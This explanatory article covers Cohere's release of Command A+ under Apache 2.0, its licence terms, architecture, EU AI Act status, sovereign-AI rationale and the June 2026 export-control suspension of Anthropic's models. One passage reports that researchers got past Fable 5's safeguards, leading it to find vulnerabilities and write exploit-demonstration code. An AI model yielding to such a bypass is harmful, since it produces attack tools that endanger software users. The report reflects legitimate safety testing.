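# Cohere's move to Apache 2.0 licensing with Command A+

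## Cohere and the release of Command A+

The Canadian company Cohere released Command A+, a large language model, on 20 May 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. This open-source licence lets anyone use, alter and share the model, commercially or not, as long as they keep the required notices. Command A+ was Cohere's most powerful language model so far, according to The Decoder's *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet*. People could already download Cohere's earlier Command models, but only for non-commercial use. A business that wanted to run one on its own machines needed a separate agreement with Cohere, and such agreements brought in most of the company's revenue.

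### The company and its customers

Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. Gomez, the chief executive, was an intern at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, when he co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Frosst also came from Google Brain. In *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, Soltys (2026) reported that Cohere had agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German developer, and keep the Cohere name.

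Cohere sells to companies and government agencies rather than consumers. BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR* names the Royal Bank of Canada and the defence contractor Thales Canada among Cohere's clients. The Canadian government also uses its services and has promoted the company as a national AI "champion".

Most of Cohere's income came from private deployment, which means running the model on the customer's own servers or in an isolated cloud account. According to company figures reported in *AI firm Cohere doubles annualized revenue to $100 million on enterprise focus* (Wang, 2025), private deployments made up roughly 85 per cent of the business in May 2025, with margins of up to 80 per cent, and most revenue came from long-term contracts. Cohere had shifted its focus to private deployment only in the third quarter of 2024. The approach appeals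 to banks, hospitals and ministries because confidential records stay inside systems they already control.

These customers were paying in part for the right to run the weights commercially. Cohere's *Introducing Command A* (2025) directed anyone interested in a private deployment to the company's sales team, and Cohere's *Command A Reasoning* (2025), published five months later, offered "bespoke pricing". Neither post breaks the price down, so it is unclear how much was for that right and how much was for installation, support and customisation.

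Customers could also pay by use, sending text to Cohere's servers and getting answers back. Cohere's documentation page *Command A* lists a price of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Cohere also launched North, a workplace platform for building and running AI agents, in January 2025, and first tried it out with customers such as the Royal Bank of Canada and LG. Agents are programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps with tools such as search or a company database. In January 2026, Cohere launched Model Vault, which runs its models for a customer on dedicated, isolated infrastructure.

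Sales were growing fast from a small base. In *Cohere Boosts Revenue Pace to $70 Million on Overseas Growth*, Victor, Mascarenhas and Muppidi put annualised revenue (the current rate of sales, scaled up to a year) at $70 million at the start of 2025. Wang, citing a source, put it at $100 million by May. BetaKit, relaying CNBC's account of a memo to investors, gave $240 million for 2025, against a target of $200 million. These figures come from leaks and do not quite agree. Wang also reported that revenue had doubled since January, which would put the starting point nearer $50 million than $70 million. Still, a collapse in sales was hardly the reason Cohere opened its strongest model the following spring.

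### Weights, open weights and licences

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them gradually until the model predicts text well, and the final weights hold what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough hardware can run the model without its developer's help, or change it, for instance by training it further on a company's own documents. A developer that keeps its weights private can charge for every use and withdraw the model at any time.

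An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. "Open source" is a stricter term, though companies often use the two interchangeably. It requires at least a licence that permits use for any purpose, and some assessors require much more. The OSAI Index grades AI models on openness, and one of its criteria is whether licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, cover the whole project, including the data sources and training code. The index's *Command A* entry reports that no information was found on the data behind Command A Reasoning.

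Command A+ would not fully pass that test either. Apache 2.0 covers its weights, but Cohere's documentation describes the training data only by broad type: publicly available information, data sets Cohere made itself (some synthetic), and material from specialised vendors. Cohere calls the model open source, though "an open-weight model under an open-source licence" is more accurate.

The licence matters because a company can have a model's weights without having the right to use them. A bank that downloaded Command A in 2025 had everything it needed to run the model in customer service, but the licence did not allow it to. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, explained that a sister model, Command A Vision, had open weights but that commercial users still had to buy a licence or pay for Cohere's hosted service. Large regulated firms, the customers Cohere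 most wants, are the least likely to ignore such a term. Cohere Labs, the company's research arm, also required people to share their contact details and accept the terms before downloading the Command A files, and told them to expect email about Cohere's products.

### The Command models from 2024 to 2026

Command A+ descends from Command R, which Cohere built for retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which software finds passages relevant to a question, often in a company's own files, and the model answers from them. Cohere offered the weights for "research and evaluation" in its launch note, *Command R*. AI Engineer's notes on a talk by Sandra Kublik date the release of Command R to 11 March 2024 and that of Command R+ to 4 April. Command R+ was about three times the size of Command R, and Willison, in *llm-command-r*, marked it as non-commercial on the day it was released. Command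 A followed in March 2025, with an emphasis on business tasks and modest hardware. That summer Cohere added three specialised versions: Command A Vision for images, Command A Reasoning, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and Command A Translate. Command A+ took over all of these tasks in May 2026, and Cohere called it the last model of the Command A family.

Cohere's licensing terms stayed much the same until Command A+. Cohere Labs released Command R+ under CC-BY-NC, a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution and forbids commercial use, and added an acceptable use policy that lists forbidden uses. More than a year later, it released Command A Reasoning under the same licence and policy.

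| Model | Released | Parameters | Languages | Terms for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 11 March 2024 | 35 billion | 10 | Research and evaluation |
| Command R+ | 4 April 2024 | 104 billion | 10 | CC-BY-NC |
| Command A | 13 March 2025 | 111 billion | 23 | CC-BY-NC |
| Command A Vision | 31 July 2025 | 112 billion | 6 | CC-BY-NC |
| Command A Reasoning | 21 August 2025 | 111 billion | 23 | CC-BY-NC |
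| Command A+ | 20 May 2026 | 218 billion | 48 | Apache 2.0 |

Not every figure went up. Command A can take in 256,000 tokens at once, and Command A+ only 128,000.

### What Cohere released in May 2026

Cohere (2026) announced Command A+ as a model for "sovereign critical infrastructure". The company often uses the term "sovereign AI" for AI that a country or organisation can run and control without depending on an outside supplier. *Introducing Command A+* (Cohere, 2026), the more technical launch post, traced the model to a year of work with customers on North, where the company had wanted one model that could replace several and run on a customer's own machines. Cohere put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

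The model takes text and images and returns text. It supports 48 languages, including every official language of the European Union. It can call outside tools and mark which tool result supports which part of an answer. Cohere gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 1 April 2025, more than a year before the release, so the model depends on those tools or on documents the user supplies for anything more recent.

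Command A+ was also Cohere's first mixture-of-experts model. The company's previous models were dense, meaning that every weight is used to process every token. A mixture of experts divides a large share of the weights into separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. According to Cohere Labs' model card, the technical description that comes with the download, Command A+ has 128 experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts, and the eight with the highest scores process the token. The model then blends their outputs in proportion to the scores. An additional shared expert processes every token.

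The term "expert" is slightly misleading because the blocks develop their specialisms during training, and nobody assigns them subjects such as law or Korean. Without correction, a router can send most of the text to a few experts while the rest learn little. Cohere Labs evened out the load by adding an adjustable bias to the router's scores.

Active parameters are the weights a model uses to process a given token. Command A+ has 25 billion of them out of 218 billion, or about 11 per cent. (The 25 billion figure comes from the model card and the documentation; Cohere's announcement gives 24 billion.) The number of active parameters largely determines how much calculation each token takes, and so how fast the model runs. The full 218 billion determine how much memory it needs, because it must keep all its experts loaded in case it uses them for the next token. Command A+ uses less than a quarter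 as many weights per token as Command A Reasoning, which is dense, but needs almost twice the storage at the same precision.

Quantization reduces storage by recording each weight with fewer bits. Cohere published the model in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions, which it labels BF16, FP8 and W4A4. At 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes, so the model fills about 436 gigabytes. The 8-bit version needs half of that, and the 4-bit version needs a little over a quarter.

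The saving comes with rounding errors, because four bits can distinguish only 16 values. These errors affect reasoning models more than most, because such models write long chains of intermediate text and each small error carries into what follows. To limit the errors, Cohere Labs rounded only the experts, which hold most of the weights, and kept the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, at full precision. It also trained the rounded model to reproduce the full-precision model's output probabilities, simulating the rounding during training so that the weights could adapt to it. By Cohere's own measurements, the three versions differ negligibly in quality. The company recommends the 4-bit version for most purposes. It fits on one or two Nvidia data-centre chips, so many firms that could not host a much larger model can run it.

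Command A+ was the first Command model released under Apache 2.0, but Cohere had already used the licence for a secondary product. Cohere (2026) released Transcribe, a speech-recognition model, under Apache 2.0 on 26 March, about eight weeks before it applied the licence to the model at the centre of its business. This contradicts VentureBeat's report, which cited a post by Gomez, that Apache 2.0 was a first for the company.

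Cohere was now giving away permission for commercial use, which it had been selling. Three explanations for the change could each be partly true. Cohere's own is that the licence gives customers control. Frosst argued in the announcement that organisations should "own their intelligence layer instead of renting it", and a licence without commercial restrictions lets them do so. A commercial explanation, which rests more on inference, is that free weights attract users who later pay for North, Model Vault or help running the model. The third is pressure from rivals. Victor and colleagues already counted cheap open models, such as those of China's DeepSeek, among Cohere's competitors in early 2025, and a non-commercial licence is hard to defend when businesses can get a capable model elsewhere without that restriction.

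## How the Apache 2.0 terms differ from those on earlier Command models

Cohere released its earlier Command weights under the "CC-BY-NC 4.0 License with Acceptable Use Addendum", which closely follows the standard CC-BY-NC 4.0 text and adds one clause of Cohere's own at the end. Creative Commons licences cover works such as writing, photographs and music, and Cohere's version still includes a sentence on setting a recording to moving images. Apache 2.0 was written for software. Its text, reproduced in *Apache License 2.0* in SPDX's catalogue of standard licences, dates from January 2004. Neither licence mentions model weights, so some of the terms fit them loosely.

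| Term | Earlier Command weights: CC-BY-NC 4.0 with addendum | Command A+: Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Only under a separate agreement with Cohere | Allowed, free of charge |
| Modification | Allowed for non-commercial purposes | Allowed for any purpose |
| Redistribution | Allowed for non-commercial purposes | Allowed for any purpose; modified versions can carry different terms |
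| Sublicensing | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Patents | No licence | Licence to the Cohere patents that the model necessarily infringes; it ends if the user brings a patent suit over the model |
| Notices when sharing | Credit, copyright and licence notices, a link to the source, a note of any changes | A copy of the licence, existing notices, a note in each changed file |
| Trademarks | No licence | No licence, except to describe where the model came from |
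| Termination | Automatic on any breach; rights return if the user fixes it within 30 days of discovering it | No general clause; only the patent licence can end, after a patent suit |
| Forbidden uses | Those in Cohere Labs' acceptable use policy | None |

### What the clauses mean

The old licence defined a non-commercial purpose as one "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Whether a use qualified depended on its purpose, whoever the user was. A charity that sold access to a chatbot running on Command A would not have qualified, while a company researcher running the model for a published experiment might have. A bank that tried Command A for a week to decide whether to buy a licence was a harder case, because its aim was commercial but Cohere had offered the first Command R weights for "research and evaluation". Cohere also reserved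 the right to collect royalties on commercial use. Apache 2.0 does not distinguish between commercial and non-commercial purposes.

Both licences let people modify the weights, for instance by fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own examples). Under the old licence, they could share a modified Command A only non-commercially and on terms that let recipients comply with Cohere's licence, so nobody could sell it. Under Apache 2.0, a company can fine-tune Command A+ and sell the new version under its own terms, including terms that forbid further copying. It does not have to publish its modified model, but if it distributes copies outside the company, it has to include the Apache licence, keep Cohere's notices and mark the files it changed.

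Sublicensing means granting someone else rights in one's own name. Under the old licence, each recipient got permission directly from Cohere, and intermediaries could not grant it. Apache 2.0 allows sublicensing, so a consultancy that installs Command A+ at a hospital can cover the model and its own software in a single contract. This is convenient for large buyers, who like one supplier to be responsible for the whole system.

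Apache 2.0 includes a patent license, whereas users of the old weights had Cohere's copyright permission but no promise about patents. Copyright protects a particular work against copying, while a patent protects an invention, such as a method for routing text between experts, even against people who never copied anything. In theory, Cohere could have allowed someone to copy an earlier model and then objected to their use of the methods in it. The Apache license covers patents that Cohere can license and that the model, as Cohere released it, necessarily infringes. It does not cover other companies' patents, or a Cohere patent that applies only because of the user's own changes.

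The patent licence also has a defensive condition. If a company that uses Command A+ sues another user, claiming that the model infringes one of the company's patents, it loses its patent licence for the model on the day it files the suit but keeps its copyright licence. This discourages patent owners from using the model while suing others for doing the same.

Under the old licence, any breach automatically ended the user's rights. The rights returned if the user fixed the breach within 30 days of discovering it, and otherwise only if Cohere expressly restored them. Apache 2.0 has no such clause for copyright, though it doesn't permit anyone to distribute copies without the required notices. Both grants are irrevocable, so Cohere can stop distributing Command A+ and choose different terms for its next model, but it cannot take the rights back from people who comply with the licence. The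 May 2026 change did not apply to older weights, and the model cards for Command A and Command A Reasoning list CC-BY-NC.

The old licence's ban on commercial use depended on Cohere's rights in the weights, because the licence placed no conditions on uses that were lawful without permission. If a court decided that copyright does not protect model weights, much of the ban could stop applying. Apache users would lose little from such a ruling, because they already have nearly all the rights they could want.

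The two licences treat liability similarly. Both provide the model as is, without warranties, and exclude nearly all claims for damages. Apache 2.0 adds that anyone who passes the model on can charge for support or a warranty, but only at their own risk. A bank that wants someone else to accept liability for failures still has to pay Cohere or another firm to do so.

### The acceptable use policy and the ban on synthetic data

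Cohere's addendum made the rights in the old licence depend on a separate document, the Cohere Labs acceptable use policy, which it cited by web address without naming a dated version. Most of the policy concerns harms such as violence, harassment, sexual exploitation, the misuse of sensitive personal information, fraud and deception. The deception rule is broad, covering deepfakes and phishing but also "misrepresenting generated content from models as human-created". The policy also applied to modified models and barred users from letting others break it.

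Its last item, which protected Cohere's business, barred users from generating synthetic data for any commercial purpose. The ban expressly covered training, benchmarking and improving modified versions of the model, along with related products and services. Synthetic data is material that a model produces to stand in for data from people or real events. A developer might have a strong model write thousands of worked answers and train a smaller model on them (known as distillation), or have it invent customer complaints to test a support chatbot. Both uses are routine, and Cohere lists synthetic data among the materials it used to train Command A+. Because the ban covered benchmarking, a company could not even use Command A to write test questions for a commercial product.

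Cohere also read the non-commercial limit broadly. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Question*, the user mrfakename asked whether the limit on one of the models applied only to hosting it or also to its outputs. A Cohere Labs representative replied that it applied to both and referred anyone who wanted an exception to the sales team.

The licence itself is less clear. It restricted copying and sharing of the weights and of material adapted from them, and a letter that the model drafts is not obviously an adaptation of its weights. But running a model means copying its weights into a computer's memory, so a company that ran one to produce commercial text was arguably copying the weights for a commercial purpose. Someone who only received text from another person's non-commercial use had a better case. A cautious legal department would still have followed Cohere's answer, since Cohere could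 settle the question by selling a licence.

Apache 2.0 contains nothing about outputs, and Cohere Labs' card for Command A+ mentions no acceptable use policy. VentureBeat pointed out that users also avoid the clauses some developers use to forbid training competing models. The drawback is that Cohere can no longer object on contractual grounds when someone uses the model for phishing or harassment, although the law still applies. The earlier terms probably did little to stop determined wrongdoers, because Cohere could not see what they did with the weights on their own machines.

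### Four users under both licences

Under the old licence, a bank that ran the model internally to summarise loan files and answer staff questions was using it commercially, even if no customer saw the output, because the bank wanted to save money. It had to contact Cohere's sales team. With Command A+, it can download the weights, fine-tune them on its own records and keep the result secret. Apache 2.0 also treats a company and the entities it controls as one licensee, so a banking group can share the model among its subsidiaries without this counting as passing it to an outside party. The bank gets no warranty and has to arrange its own support.

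Cloud firms that want to sell access to the model gain even more. Under the old terms, they could not host Command A for paying customers without a deal with Cohere. They can now host Command A+, set their own prices and pay Cohere nothing. Apache's notice requirements do not apply when customers only send and receive text, because they get no copy of the weights, but they do apply if a firm sells machines with the model installed. Firms can impose their own acceptable use rules on customers. They can also advertise that they run Cohere's Command A+, since that describes the model's origin, but they cannot use Cohere's name or logo in a way that suggests a partnership.

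Under the old terms, a startup that wanted to train its own model on the outputs faced both Cohere's view that outputs were non-commercial and an explicit ban on commercial synthetic data. With Command A+, the startup can generate any number of examples and train a competing model on them. Even if the new model counted as a "derivative work" of Command A+, Apache 2.0 allows commercial derivative works, and the startup would only have to include the licence and notices when it distributed the model.

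The startup should produce those examples with downloaded weights, because the Apache terms do not govern Cohere's own service. According to Cohere's documentation, people who use the company's deployments are subject to their commercial agreements, which include its Usage Policy. Cohere may also use de-identified data from the environments it hosts in limited circumstances, where the customer's settings and the terms of service permit it. Cohere has no access to text that customers process on their own machines.

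A university lab gains the least. It could already download Command A, study it, change it and publish the changed weights, as long as it did so non-commercially and followed the acceptable use policy. Its researchers first had to give Cohere their contact details, a step that is absent from the Command A+ card. The main difference is for companies that come out of the lab. A doctoral student's startup needed Cohere's permission to use a model the lab had fine-tuned from Command A, but it can put one fine-tuned from Command A+ into a product without Cohere's permission. Company-funded research also becomes simpler, because nobody has to decide whether its purpose is primarily commercial.

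### Whether this was a first

Cohere released Transcribe, a speech-recognition model, under Apache 2.0 before Command A+, so the claim relayed by VentureBeat that Command A+ was its first model under that license is wrong. Cohere Labs' *Cohere Transcribe* (2026) reports that the model has 2 billion parameters and that Cohere trained it from scratch.

An older precedent is Aya 101, a language model released under Apache 2.0. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Aya 101* lists that licence and describes a model with 13 billion parameters that follows instructions in 101 languages. Willison (2024), in *Aya*, reported on 13 February 2024 that the model and its training data were available under the same licence. Cohere's research arm led the project, which involved more than 3,000 independent researchers in 119 countries. Aya was therefore more open than Command A+, whose training data Cohere has not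 released.

In *License*, a Hugging Face discussion of Command R, users asked Cohere to switch to a permissive licence such as Apache. Cohere replied that it had released the weights so that researchers and developers could experiment with them, "specifically for non-commercial purposes". It said it had started from the Creative Commons licence because people already knew it and other AI developers had used it. The reply also cited Aya as an example of a model under Apache 2.0, so Cohere was familiar with the permissive option and chose not to use it for Command.

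Aya and Transcribe differ from Command A+ in commercially important ways. Aya was a research project that Cohere's researchers built by fine-tuning mT5, a multilingual model Google had already released. Transcribe only turns speech into text. Command A+ is the first of Cohere's leading general-purpose language models to have a licence that permits commercial use. This claim is narrower than the one VentureBeat relayed, but it concerns the part of the business where Cohere had the most to lose.

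### What stayed closed

The Open Source Initiative has approved Apache 2.0 as an open-source licence. Ordinary software is open source if it is released under an approved licence with its source code. AI models are harder to classify because a developer can release the weights but keep the training data and code that produced them private.

The initiative published a separate definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make modification possible, developers must provide the weights, the full code used to train and run the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They do not have to release all the data, but they must describe where it came from and how they selected and processed it.

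Command A+ is not open-source AI by the initiative's definition. It meets the requirement for weights, and users can run it with vLLM and Transformers, two widely used open-source software packages, but it does not meet the other requirements. Cohere's documentation describes the training only in general terms. The model was trained first on a large unlabelled collection, then on labelled examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. Cohere says it removed duplicates and filtered out harmful or low-quality material, but does not explain how. Nobody could rebuild the model from this description, and the release did not include the training code.

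The technical documentation for Command A+ is also less detailed than that for Command A. Cohere Labs' card for Command A links to a full technical report, while the Command A+ card refers readers to a blog post. The Command A+ card describes the model's design in some detail, including how the router chooses experts and how Cohere reduced rounding errors, but developers can learn much less from it about how to train a similar model.

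The September 2025 OSAI Index entry on Command A Reasoning found no training code, no preprint describing that model, and no copy of the weights from before the final stages of training. It also marked the model down for its non-commercial licence and for making people accept an agreement before downloading. Command A+ would do better on both counts, but the new licence doesn't fill the gaps in code and data, and the three versions of Command A+ on the model card are all of the finished model.

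For most companies, access to the training data matters less than the right to run the weights. A bank can test Command A+ on its own documents and adjust it without the training data, but it cannot check whether that data included a published benchmark's questions, or retrain the model without a source that later turns out to be unlawful. Access matters more to researchers who study how training shapes a model's behaviour.

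Cohere has published one further document about the data, the *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026). It gives April 2026 as the end of data collection, a year past the model's stated knowledge cutoff. Material for the later stages of training might account for the difference. Cohere ran its own web crawler until August 2025, and outside parties may have used crawlers to build some of the other data sets. Cohere's policy is that crawlers should respect paywalls and robots.txt, a file in which website owners tell automated visitors what to leave alone. The content covers fields such as education, government, science and technology. The summary gives more detail than Cohere's documentation but is still far from a list of sources. European law required Cohere to publish such a summary whatever licence it chose.

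### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties also apply to companies outside the Union that make a model available there, including by download. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Command A+ almost certainly qualifies. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 25 billion active parameters passes that threshold after about 0.7 trillion tokens.

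The European Commission's *Article 53*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, exempts providers from some of the duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution. The provider also has to publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Article 54 similarly exempts providers outside the Union from having to appoint an authorised representative there.

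| Duty | Without the exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Required | Not required |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Required | Not required |
| Authorised representative, for providers outside the Union | Required | Not required |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| Public summary of training content | Required | Required |

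Cohere's old licence would not have qualified for the exemption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) were published on 18 July 2025, ten months before Command A+. They rule out the exemption for models whose licences restrict use to non-commercial or research purposes, or require users to obtain a separate commercial licence. They also exclude models that providers monetise, including by charging businesses while giving academics free access, which closely describes the earlier Command models.

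The download form for Command A Reasoning could also have disqualified Cohere from the exemption, even with a permissive licence. The Commission treats the compulsory collection of personal data as a kind of payment, unless the provider uses the data only to keep the model secure and makes no commercial gain from it. The contact details that Cohere Labs (2025) required on the form were also used for marketing emails.

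By choosing Apache 2.0, however, Cohere gave up more control over harmful uses than the exemption required. It could have kept some of its acceptable use policy, because the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on generating child abuse material would probably pass, but the ban on commercial synthetic data would not, since it protected a business interest. The Open Source Initiative is stricter and does not accept restrictions on fields of use.

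Command A+ appears to satisfy the conditions on licence and publication. Paid products such as North and Model Vault do not disqualify it, because the Commission's guidelines allow optional paid services as long as people can still use the model freely without them. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, and this condition is harder to check from outside. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the same rule of thumb, Command A+ would reach that figure after about 67 trillion tokens. The Commission also counts computation spent on later training and on generating private synthetic data, which would lower the number of tokens needed. The model is probably below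 the threshold, but outsiders cannot confirm this because Cohere's model card and documentation give neither the training computation nor the number of tokens.

Companies that modify Command A+ will rarely take on these duties. As a guide, the Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If a company cannot find or estimate that figure, and the model does not carry systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations. For Command A+, that equals fine-tuning on roughly 220 billion tokens, far more than a bank would need to adapt the model to its loan files.

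Cohere has until 2 August 2027 to bring Command A and Command A Vision into compliance because both were on the market before 2 August 2025. Command A+ came later and does not get this extra time. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cohere therefore still has to maintain its copyright policy and training summary and cooperate with regulators.

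The exemption probably saved Cohere little work. Its public documentation for Command A+ already covers much of what companies building on a model would otherwise be entitled to, including the architecture, the hardware requirements, and the types of training data. Cohere (2025) had also announced that it intended to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which providers can use to show that they meet their duties. Cohere's technical launch post for Command A+ presents the licence as a way to give developers direct access to the model and does not mention the AI Act, so there is no good reason to think the exemption was one of Cohere's motives.

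## The view that open weights give customers control

Cohere says it chose the Apache 2.0 licence because people, companies and governments should own the AI they depend on. Nick Frosst has made this argument most often. When Cohere released Command A+, he wrote on X that AI could go the way of the internet and mobile phones, where a few dominant firms left most users with less power, or it could "empower the people that use it". He added in a video that people have to own the technology, which "only happens if things are open-sourced", according to BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source*.

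Frosst also championed the licence inside the company, according to Gomez, who wrote that the choice had taken many discussions. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (McLauchlan, 2026) likewise describes Frosst as a main champion of Cohere's open releases.

Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, applied the argument to countries. He compared renting AI from a few providers to depending on a single source of energy, and warned that a change in company policy or a political dispute could cut off vital systems at once. Neither he nor co-founder Nick Frosst means that a country must build everything itself. Romanska (2026), in *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI*, reported that Frosst compared sovereign AI to Canada's nuclear industry, whose plants operate under domestic oversight but use imported parts.

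On this view, a hospital that sends its records to a hosted model depends on the supplier to keep offering the model at an affordable price, and on the supplier's government to keep allowing it. A contract gives only partial protection, because a government order can override it. If the hospital holds the weights on its own machines, nobody outside can switch the model off. If it also has a permanent right to use and alter the weights, it does not depend on Cohere either, since another firm can host, adapt or support the model. A private sale can provide the weights, but an open licence gives everyone the right to use and alter them, including the firms that would have to take over if Cohere failed.

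### How a permissive licence serves sovereign AI

"Sovereign AI" has no settled definition. According to Nolan's *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (2026), some people use the term to mean control over data, others the ability to train leading models from scratch, and others only that sensitive information stays inside a country's borders. Governments and companies can therefore claim progress without meeting the more demanding definitions.

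Gomez complained that sovereignty is often just marketing and proposed three tests for it. The customer must be able to adapt the model to its own needs and decide when to update it. The customer's data must sit on domestic infrastructure that no third party can access remotely. The customer must also be able to move the system to another cloud or its own machines, and keep it running if outside services shut down.

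Apache 2.0 helps customers most with updates and continuity. Once a customer has a copy of Command A+, Cohere cannot withdraw it, charge more for it or force the customer to replace it. This matters to organisations that must test a system before relying on it. A hospital that has checked how the model summarises patient notes can keep that exact version for ten years, whereas the supplier of a hosted model can change or retire it from one day to the next.

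Having the weights protects a customer well against a sudden cut-off, but does little to stop it falling behind over several years. The licence doesn't oblige Cohere to produce anything further. The model's knowledge ends in April 2025, and a customer that wants a more capable successor will have to accept whatever terms Cohere or another developer sets.

The licence also covers only the model. Gomez told Nolan that "domestically controlled infrastructure is the first piece of the puzzle", meaning the chips, power and data centres. Most countries have little of this. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to figures from the research firm Epoch AI cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). A ministry that runs Command A+ on its own premises probably uses chips from Nvidia,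 an American company.

The model's modest hardware needs may help sovereignty as much as its licence does. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models that can run in smaller data centres, rather than try to match American systems. The 4-bit version of Command A+ fits on one or two data-centre chips, so a country with few chips can still run many copies. The free licence would be much less useful to such a country if the model needed a whole hall of machines.

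### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Cohere announced in April 2026 that it planned to combine with the German developer Aleph Alpha, less than four weeks before it released Command A+. Constellation Research's *Cohere acquires Aleph Alpha to form US AI counterweight* (2026) reported that Schwarz Group, the retail company that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, had committed $600 million in financing. The two developers described the combined business as an independent alternative to leading American laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan, citing the *Financial Times*, valued the combined business at around $20 billion.

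Two months before the deal, Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on AI and launched a "sovereign technology alliance". Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, described the merger as part of a wider effort by countries such as France, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates to develop alternatives to American and Chinese technology.

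Cohere announced on 16 September that it had signed a definitive agreement with Aleph Alpha, which still needed final regulatory approval. The combined company plans to have headquarters in Berlin and Toronto, more than 1,000 employees, and a research centre at Aleph Alpha's office in Heidelberg. Ilhan Scheer, one of Aleph Alpha's two chief executives, is to become chief operating officer. Cohere also pointed to the companies' existing partnerships with public bodies in Canada and Europe.

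European governments are an obvious market for this pitch. The EU relies on foreign suppliers for more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing, according to official figures that Nolan reported. Germany, France and the Netherlands had already moved some public-sector infrastructure off Microsoft. On 3 June the European Commission proposed measures that included a law intended to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

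The market may be smaller than the speeches about it suggest. Under the proposed rules, only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard, and the rest would stay open to all suppliers. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble". Cohere also faces a well-placed competitor, France's Mistral, on which many European politicians pinned their hopes that month.

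The open licence lets a German ministry keep and run the model even if its relationship with Cohere ends. This helps Cohere, a partly Canadian company, answer the fair objection that buying from it only replaces dependence on one foreign supplier with dependence on another. The merger plan came before the release, so this could have been one of Cohere's motives, but this is an inference from the timing and the customers.

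### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Three weeks after Command A+ was released, the US government gave Cohere a clear example of the risk the company had been describing. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards.

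On the Friday evening, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its less powerful Claude models stayed available.

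Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The bypass led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and no reason to recall a commercial product. Every other model it later tested could produce the same demonstration, including some of its own older and weaker ones.

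The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed that exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it alarmed politicians abroad. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Wachter told Nolan that Europeans had long known that they depended on American technology but had never faced the "kill switch".

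Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the company had received a "huge number of inbounds" from businesses and governments, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. The article also reported that Augure, another Toronto AI company, had seen a rise in enquiries. Pineau gave no figures, and the enquiries may not lead to contracts. She said business customers wanted to diversify both their models and the platforms they use to manage them, so some of the interest may have been in Cohere's paid software rather than its free weights.

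The episode strongly supports the claim that hosted AI carries a political risk. A government cut off customers around the world within hours, over the supplier's objections, and customers could not have prevented it. In an interview recorded before the news broke, Frosst had warned that a country that sometimes shuts off access is "not a foundation you can build on". BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?* carried the interview afterwards. But Cohere chose its licence at least 23 days before the order, so the order cannot explain that choice.

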